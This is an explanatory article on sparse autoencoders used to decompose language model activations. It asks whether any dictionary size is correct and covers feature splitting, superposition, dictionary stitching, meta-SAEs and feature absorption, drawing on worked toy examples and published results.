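# Is there a correct granularity for decomposing a language model's internal representations?

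## Sparse dictionaries and the question of their size

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, into simpler parts. It learns a dictionary, a long list of directions in space, and rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one concept a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a mention of tennis. They must choose the number of entries before training, and a dictionary with a million entries tends to describe the same model in much narrower concepts than one with a thousand. None of these levels of detail is obviously the correct one.

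### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector for each token, often thousands of numbers long, called an activation. (Embedding models, which people use for search, produce one such vector for a whole text.) Later layers compute from these activations, so anyone who could interpret them would know a good deal about what the model is doing.

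In many layers, the arithmetic treats each coordinate of an activation separately, and such a coordinate is called a neuron. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, which complicates the obvious approach of reading an activation one coordinate at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model they studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

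Part of the reason that neurons respond to several features may be trivial. Suppose a model stores two features (properties of the input, such as "is in French") along perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the model stores them separately. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to argue that polysemantic neurons depend on the choice of coordinates and do not prove that features overlap. The solution would be to find the features' directions and read along those instead. A less trivial possibility is that the model has more features than coordinates.

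### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

Sparse dictionaries rest on two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents features as directions, and an activation $x$ is a weighted sum of them:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $z_i$ measures how strongly the text has that feature. Computing $z_i$ from the text may take many layers and complicated operations. Only the last step, from features to activation, has to be a plain sum. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds an argument based on how networks compute. A neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a feature lies along a direction, the next layer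 can pick it out in one step, while other formats would take several.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle. The weak version is so permissive that hardly any result could refute it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". Using an SAE assumes an intermediate version, in which directions cover enough of what the model represents to make a list of them worth having.

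The other hypothesis is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Almost perpendicular directions overlap slightly, which causes interference: a feature that is present also produces a weak signal for every other feature whose direction overlaps with its own. This interference is usually small because features are sparse, meaning that any one text contains only a few of the features the model represents.

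Shi and colleagues work through a small example in which a model stores two features in a single number, the value of the first minus the value of the second. A positive number means the first feature is present, a negative number means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each occurs independently in one text in a hundred, both occur together in only one text in ten thousand.

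Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that when at most $k$ features are active at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store $m$ features and read each one back, approximately, with a single weighted sum. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This means researchers can't rely on a layer's width to choose a dictionary size, because the width gives almost no indication of how many features the layer holds.

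### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

If both hypotheses hold, finding the features means finding the directions $a_i$ without knowing in advance what they are or how many there are. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues used SAEs for this. An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of $m$ numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

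$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the SAE's $m$ units is called a latent. A latent is active when its entry in $f(x)$ is above zero, and it then adds its decoder direction, a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction. Latents are not guaranteed to match features, which are properties of the input as the model represents it.

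Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make a loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using many latents, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. Ideally $S$ would count the active latents, but a count gives training no useful gradient. The original design therefore sums the latents' values (the L1 penalty). It uses the ReLU function for $\sigma$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. However, the L1 penalty pushes the value of every active latent towards zero. Training could also lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by making the latents' values smaller and the decoder directions longer, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each direction at one.

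In a toy example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three latents: "French" with direction $(1, 0)$, "question" with $(0, 1)$ and "computer code" with $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The offsets are zero, and the encoder multiplies the activation by these same directions.

- A question in French gives the activation $(2, 3)$. The encoder computes 2, 3 and −3.6, and the ReLU turns these into 2, 3 and 0. The decoder returns $2(1,0) + 3(0,1) = (2,3)$, which is exact. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, all of it penalty.
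- A piece of code gives $(-3, -4)$. The encoder computes −3, −4 and 5, so only "computer code" is active, and the reconstruction is again exact. Three features fit into two dimensions.
- A program with comments in French gives $2(1,0) + 5(-0.6,-0.8) = (-1,-4)$. The encoder now computes −1, −4 and 3.8. "French" stays silent, and the reconstruction is $(-2.28, -3.04)$, with a squared error of 2.56. This is interference, and it does little harm as long as such programs are rare.

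A later variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) applied it to language models. With $k = 1$, the toy dictionary represents the French question as 3 units of "question", reconstructs it as $(0, 3)$ and loses the French. In a looser variant, BatchTopK, $k$ is only an average over a batch of inputs during training, so a complicated text can use more latents than a simple one.

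### The two settings that control granularity

A researcher who trains an SAE thus makes two decisions about its level of detail. One is the dictionary size, or width, which is the number $m$ of latents. The other is L0, the average number of latents active on one input, which TopK sets directly and $\lambda$ sets indirectly. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare width to the number of words in a language and L0 to the number of words a speaker may use to describe a situation. The two trade off against each other because a larger vocabulary allows shorter descriptions.

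The toy dictionary also shows this if we add a fourth latent, "question in French", with direction $(0.55, 0.83)$, and keep $k = 1$. On the activation $(2, 3)$, the new latent scores 3.61, more than any other, and reproduces the activation exactly by itself (up to rounding). The French question then has two exact descriptions. The dictionary with three latents splits it into French and a question, with an L0 of 2 on this input, while the dictionary with four treats it as a single thing, with an L0 of 1. The vector $(2, 3)$ doesn't determine which description is better.

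Gao and colleagues point out that, at the limit of this trade-off, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly, because it would have a separate latent for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would explain nothing. The usefulness of an invented compound word also depends on how often its parts occur separately. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree" for the view. The word works until the speaker sees a tree standing alone and can describe it only as a sidewalktree with no sidewalk.

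Granularity is how broad or narrow the concepts are that the latents respond to. For example, when a question mark follows a quotation in a novel, the active latent in a small dictionary may be one for all punctuation. A larger dictionary may have a latent for question marks, and a still larger one may have separate latents for question marks that follow a quotation and those that don't. "Punctuation", "question mark" and "question mark after a quotation" are all true descriptions of this token, and a person could understand any of them.

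However, the narrow latents may replace the broad one instead of joining it, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) explains that the "punctuation" direction is then included in the decoder directions for commas, full stops and question marks, so the reconstruction loses nothing. But the dictionary no longer has a single latent for punctuation, and a reader who wants one must work out which narrow latents to combine.

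Researchers choose the number of latents without knowing the number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a single layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. These figures are not estimates of how many features each model has. They are only upper limits on the number of active latents, because some latents stop activating during training and never recover.

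We also cannot count the features directly, because there is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a model has discovered that we have not. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes the number of features depend on what "sufficiently large" means, which raises the same problem as choosing a dictionary size.

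### What "correct" could mean

Leask and colleagues set the most demanding standard. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (the only such set), complete (no necessary feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). These conditions have indirect consequences for size. Completeness rules out dictionaries that are too small, and atomicity rules out those that fill their extra space with compounds such as "question in French". Uniqueness means that if two sizes yield different sets, at most one is canonical.

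People who ask for the "correct" dictionary size can mean at least three different things, and some don't mean a size that yields canonical units.

**The dictionary recovers features the model really has.** On this reading, the number $M$ in the sum above has a true value, and a dictionary is correct when its latents match the $M$ directions. The right size is then something to discover, like the number of chemical elements. Peng and colleagues take this view and suppose that $M$ is probably very large. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Defending the claim requires showing that no other dictionary would fit the activations equally well.

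**The dictionary is the one that scores best on a stated criterion.** Researchers choose a score, such as the number of bits needed to transmit the activations, and use the dictionary size that optimizes it. This can give a definite answer even if the model has no true list of features, but the answer is only as good as the score. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction error, the obvious candidate, does not fairly compare dictionaries of different sizes, because a wider dictionary can reach a low error more easily. The best score also does not show that a dictionary has captured the model's true features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress that a sparse dictionary with minimal reconstruction error is one way of describing the activations, not necessarily the only one.

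On one reading, the correct dictionary is the one that works best for a stated task, which the researcher finds by trying several sizes. Leask and colleagues recommend this approach for as long as nobody has found canonical units. It assumes the least about the model, and there may be as many correct sizes as there are tasks. For detecting punctuation, a single broad latent is more useful than a complete set of indivisible punctuation features, even if those are exactly the features the model has. However, success on one task may not carry over to the next. Two dictionaries can perform equally well on every test so far and still differ in a way that only a new use will reveal. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

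## What changes when the dictionary grows

One way to look for a correct size is to train several dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the number of latents. If some size captured the model's own list of features, new latents should stop appearing and old ones should stop changing beyond that size. Researchers have compared sizes from 512 latents to 34 million and have not found such a point. Adding latents has several effects at once, and some look more like progress than others.

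### Splitting in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same 512-neuron layer, keeping the sparsity penalty fixed. One example they followed across the dictionaries was base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed active on every token of such strings. The one with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

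Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart, since one preferred letters and the other digits. Both raised the probability of almost the same next tokens, but the digit latent raised the probability of further digits much less. This is probably because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a token with a lone digit never has another digit right after it. The third latent had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the strings that activated each latent most, and only the third latent's strings contained ordinary readable text.

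This split supports using larger dictionaries, because it follows a real distinction that nobody had thought to look for. The finer latents also differ in their effects on the model's output, which isn't used to train the SAE. For example, the smallest dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, a version for machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while one for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

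The same example is also a warning that a larger dictionary's latents may not match the model's own units. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, which the researchers had not expected. The model may treat "the in a physics text" as one thing. Bricken and colleagues argue that this could help it because a dedicated unit can predict the next word more sharply than a general push towards nouns added to a general push towards physics words. Alternatively, the model may represent "the" and "physics" separately, and the SAE may have combined them because one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. The researchers suspected that the first explanation was at least partly right, but examining the dictionary alone can't settle the question.

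Bricken and colleagues traced the latents for technical writing across three dictionary sizes and found that latents merge as well as split as the dictionary grows. The structure is therefore "more complex than a tree", in which a larger dictionary would only add branches to a smaller one.

"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, and that these true features lie in tight clusters of similar directions. A dictionary with too few latents would cover each cluster with a handful of broader ones. It would summarize the true list, so choosing the wrong size would lose only detail. The conjecture would also explain why small dictionaries contain latents that are active on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, even though the model has no obvious reason to devote capacity to them. In larger dictionaries,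 these latents split into many latents for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the output.

Splitting is weak evidence for the conjecture. A model with a finite list of true features would produce splitting until the dictionary was big enough to hold the list, but a model whose concepts can be subdivided forever would also produce it, at every dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues recognized this, writing that some features might be continuous curves or surfaces with no unique description as a finite list, so the "correct number of features" may not be well defined.

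The coverage measurements in "Towards Monosemanticity" don't point to a stopping place. The paper replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions survived. The figure was 79% with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072, which is 256 latents for every neuron. The paper predicts a long tail, where each further gain takes more latents than the last.

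### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

A one-layer model contains very little knowledge, so the long tail is easier to study in a larger one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied three SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents and were trained on activations from the middle of the model. Their latents covered famous people, bugs in code, and some safety-relevant subjects, such as deception.

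Templeton and colleagues worked out which combination of dictionary size and training time gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing, and found that the best size keeps growing as the amount of computing increases. They were not searching for a correct size. On that approach, the right dictionary is the largest one you can train properly with the computing available. They acknowledged that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability, their actual goal.

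The nominal sizes also overstate how much of each dictionary was in use. The researchers called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live latents. So the largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about eleven times as many live ones. Better training might reduce the share of dead latents, as the researchers expected.

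Splitting occurred again at this scale. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE became two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The researchers also found a group of latents about earthquakes near these, but only in the two larger SAEs. None of the nearest latents in the smallest SAE was about earthquakes, so the larger dictionaries seem to have added a subject here instead of dividing one.

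To find out how many subjects were still missing, Templeton and colleagues checked families of concepts one concept at a time. They gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-twentieth-century physicists "such as" Feynman would not count, but one that said "especially" Feynman would barely qualify.

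Even the largest SAE had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

What decides whether a concept gets a latent is, to a large extent, how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They kept to concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often each name occurs in text like the SAEs' training data. Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones did not. For each SAE there was a frequency $p_{50}$ at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent, and it was always slightly below one over the number of live latents:

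$$p_{50} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

For the largest SAE, with 12 million live latents, this means a concept that occurs a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. They concluded that, as a rule of thumb, a dictionary needs roughly a billion live latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, about eighty times as many as their largest SAE had.

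They tentatively suggest that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary contains the $N$ most common concepts, its rarest concept will have a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

A complete dictionary looks hard to build, because it would have to be large enough to include the rarest concepts the model represents, and the supply of ever rarer concepts has no obvious end. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains. They estimated that extracting every feature from every layer with their method would take much more computing than training the model had. They didn't know how many features there were, or whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it.

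The rule has some weaknesses. The counts come from searching for the word alone, so uses of the verb "lead" inflate the count for the metal. The SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's, so it is hard to tell whether a concept lacks a latent because it was rare in the SAE's training text or in the model's. The number of live latents also depends on the sample. A latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would very likely look dead in a sample of ten million.

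A missing latent does not prove that the reconstruction has lost the concept, because other latents can specify it in combination. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City.

### Stitching dictionaries together

San Francisco and earthquakes are single cases, so they don't show how much of a dictionary's growth goes into finer division and how much into new material. Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to measure this. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, each twice the size of the one before. All eight were trained on 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty.

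| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The number of active latents levels off early, at a little over 40. The error keeps falling, by 18% at the first doubling of the dictionary and 6% at the last, with no sharp bend that would single out one of these sizes.

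Stitching works because an SAE's output is a sum with one term for each latent, so a researcher can take a term from one SAE and add it to another. Leask and colleagues added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error again. A drop in error means the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise means the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now contains it twice. Suppose an activation contains 2 units of "French" and the smaller SAE reconstructs them correctly. Adding a second "French" latent brings the total to 4, an error of 2 units, which is the same error as leaving French out.

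Trying every combination of latents would take far too long, so the researchers used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They compared the decoder direction $w_i$ of each latent in the larger SAE with every decoder direction $v_j$ in the smaller SAE and kept the highest value. They called the latent novel if

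$$\max_j \frac{w_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert v_j \rVert} < \theta$$

and otherwise a reconstruction latent. For GPT-2 they set the threshold $\theta$ at 0.7, because latents below that value tended to reduce the error and latents above it tended to increase it.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 were classified as novel relative to the smaller one. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher when the "make sure" latent is active than when it is not, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half the reduction achieved by doubling the dictionary size.

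Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of equal size and found that 94% of the latents were reconstruction latents. The share was only 57% between SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, so most of the novelty in the larger SAE seems to come from its larger size.

The reconstruction latents have to be swapped in, because adding them would count things twice. Leask and colleagues linked a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger whenever their similarity was above the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. These swaps almost always lowered L0, meaning that the larger SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the linked groups, they could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 in four stages.

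Some of the groups had one latent from the smaller SAE and several from the larger, which is ordinary feature splitting. In others, one latent from the larger SAE was close to several from the smaller, as if it had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of them active at a time. A larger one can give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so that "blue square" activates only one. This makes the representation sparser but adds no information.

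So stitching gives good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. It doesn't show that every dictionary is, since one larger than any in the study could still be complete. The line between novel and reconstruction latents is also partly a matter of choice, because no fixed degree of similarity separates a new concept from a variation on an old one. When the researchers repeated the experiment on two published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, they had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.4.

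Many features persist as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE they trained on the same embedding models.

### Taking latents apart

If larger dictionaries combine concepts, it should be possible to separate those concepts again. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first. It expresses each latent's direction as a sum of a few meta-latents. Their meta-SAE for the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each latent.

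The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that begin with R, among other things. The one for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems, and, less predictably, Californian cities.

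To test whether such decompositions make sense in general, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe the latents and meta-latents in words. They then gave it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, and "science, famous people, Germany" is enough to pick out Einstein from four unrelated subjects. A good score shows that the decompositions are on topic, but they could still leave out a great deal.

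The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so the decompositions leave out 45% of what distinguishes the latents from one another. Some of the remainder may be noise, or parts too rare to get their own meta-latent. But some of it may be specific to Einstein, beyond his being a famous German scientist, in which case the Einstein latent is more than a combination of its meta-latents.

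A more basic doubt is whether the model itself builds its representation of Einstein this way. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that similar features have similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. If "Einstein" and "Newton" both make words about physics more likely, their directions will overlap even if the model treats each man as a single indivisible unit. A meta-SAE would pick up that overlap and represent it with a meta-latent for scientists. We would therefore expect an interpretable decomposition whether latents were built from parts or merely resembled each other. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require looking at how later layers use the directions.

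The researchers also had to choose the number 2,304, so the question of size arises again at this lower level. The method doesn't guarantee that "science and scientists" can't be divided further.

The meta-latents that make up a large dictionary's latents look a lot like the entries of a small dictionary. Many have directions close to those of latents in the ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

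Together with the stitching results, this is evidence against a canonical size. Small dictionaries have simpler entries but leave some features out, while larger ones fill those gaps but also combine simple entries into compounds. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a dictionary that is unique, complete and atomic. That is plausible for GPT-2 Small and this kind of SAE, but less secure as a general claim, because they decomposed only one large dictionary and used the same sparsity penalty for every GPT-2 SAE. A training method that did not reward compounds might fill the gaps without producing them.

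### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues therefore advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, but their tests suggest that the best size is hard to guess in advance. In one test, they trained simple classifiers on eight datasets, with labels such as the language of a text or the sentiment of an Amazon review. Each classifier could read only one latent, which should be enough if the dictionary has a latent for the labelled property. Larger dictionaries did better on some datasets and worse on others.

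In a second test, the researchers tried to remove a concept by switching off up to 50 of the latents most relevant to one class of texts. They then checked whether this harmed the classifier for that class without harming the others. Larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not at every increase in size. Splitting may be the reason, since 50 narrow latents cover less of a concept than 50 broad ones.

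Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right dictionary size for a task. They studied only two language models and no dictionary nearly as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They are also unsure whether canonical units exist, though they say a method other than a larger SAE could find them. Their advice is easiest to follow when the task comes with labelled examples, because researchers can use these to test which candidate dictionary works best.

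## How the training objective splits, merges and hides features

The dictionaries in a size comparison all describe the same activations, so they differ because of how researchers design and train them. The training loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity term that favours few active latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction error is directly linked to the model's behaviour. The preference for sparsity is the researcher's choice. When several descriptions reconstruct the activations equally well, this preference determines which one training finds, and the result often doesn't have the simplest parts.

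### Six latents or nine

The coloured shapes of Leask and colleagues are the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions of length one, and every input has one colour and one shape. A blue square gives the activation $b + s$, where $b$ is the direction for "blue" and $s$ the direction for "square". Two dictionaries reconstruct it exactly:

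- With six latents, one for each colour and each shape, "blue" and "square" are both active with a value of 1. L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$.
- With nine latents, one for each combination, only "blue square" is active. Its direction is $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$, which has length one, and its value is $\sqrt{2}$. L0 is 1 and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$.

An ordinary encoder can produce the second set of values. For the "blue square" latent, it takes the dot product of the activation with $\sqrt{2}(b+s)$ and subtracts $\sqrt{2}$. The result is $\sqrt{2}$ for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle or a red square. The result is negative for a red circle, so the ReLU sets it to 0.

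The dictionary of nine compounds therefore has a 29% lower loss, although the model still represents colour and shape separately. The difference is larger in a TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$, where the six-latent dictionary loses either the colour or the shape of every input, a squared error of 1, while the nine-latent dictionary reconstructs every input exactly. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) credits Till (2024) with an early warning about this, using the example of an SAE that learns a "red triangle" latent when the real features are "red" and "triangle".

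The number of latents that compounds need limits how many a dictionary can hold. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 latents as separate parts and 100 as combinations, and adding ten textures raises these figures to 30 and 1,000. Most combinations don't fit in a small dictionary but do in a large one, which explains why Leask and colleagues found more compounds as their dictionaries grew.

Compounds also reconstruct activations poorly when the strengths of their parts vary independently. If a vivid blue square gives $2b + s$, the closest the "blue square" latent can get is $1.5b + 1.5s$, with a squared error of 0.5, while the six separate latents still reconstruct it exactly. We should therefore expect compounds mainly where features occur together often and in steady proportions.

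A broad latent splits into narrower ones even more easily. If each text is about only one branch of mathematics, one latent is active whether the dictionary has a single "mathematics" latent or separate ones for algebra and geometry, so the sparsity penalty does not favor keeping the broad latent. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to the loss, which scores each input separately and so does not reward using the same latent for the same concept across inputs. The paper proposes an additional penalty that compares inputs.

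### How a specific latent silences a general one

Splitting produces a set of narrow latents that a reader can recombine. Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and appears intact. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term for a latent that seems to track a general concept but does not activate in some cases, where a more specific latent activates in its place.

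Their main example has a parent feature, "starts with S", and a child feature, the word "short". The child never occurs without the parent. Call their directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, and suppose these are perpendicular and of length one. The word "short" then gives the activation $f_1 + f_2$, and other words with S give $f_1$ (plus features of their own, which we can ignore here). The proof in *A is for Absorption* considers a family of dictionaries with two latents, in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction has moved into the child's latent:

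| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

For a word like "sun", the parent latent has the value 1 and the child latent 0, so the reconstruction is $f_1$, which is exact. For "short", the parent latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the child latent 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

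which is exact for every $\delta$. The reconstruction error therefore can't distinguish these dictionaries. The sparsity penalty can. If the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and together with the child with probability $p_{11}$, the average sum of the latents' values is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta)$$

The sum falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. If the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so that $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, the sum is 0.30 with no absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. Full absorption occurs at $\delta = 1$, where the parent latent does not activate on "short".

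The child's decoder direction gets longer as $\delta$ rises, which makes the reduction look too large. If we fix its length at one, as Bricken and colleagues did, the total for "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1. This is the same reduction as for the blue square. Jin and colleagues proved that the total falls for any strengths of the two features, because the longest side of a right-angled triangle is always shorter than the other two sides together.

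The proof covers only this family of dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether training from a random start would produce absorption. Chanin and colleagues tested this with artificial activations made from four perpendicular features, using an SAE with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stopped firing when the child was present. So an SAE can fail to recover the true features even when it has exactly as many latents as there are features.

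Absorption can be partial. If the parent feature's strength varies, a single child latent can't reproduce both features exactly, so the parent latent can stay weakly active to correct the sum. In one run, the parent latent's activation was 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, and 0 when the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption also appeared in a weaker form when the child feature occurred with the parent only 95% of the time.

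The same pattern appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. Absorption helps this SAE by freeing an active latent to represent something else, which is useful only if active latents are scarce. They were slightly scarce in this experiment. Based on the features' probabilities, an average of 2.14 of the twelve features were present at once, and the SAE had an average of 2 active latents to represent them.

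### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is known for every input. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list some words with their first letters and end with an unfinished line for a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the activation on the new word and trained a linear probe on 80% of the words. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the whole activation, so it shows how well any such sum could identify the letter. They compared the probe with SAEs of about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind.

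For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one or two latents stood out clearly, but no SAE performed as well as the probe. In SAEs with a low L0, these latents were rarely active on words with the wrong letter but missed many words with the right one. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed fewer words with the right letter but were active more often on words with the wrong one.

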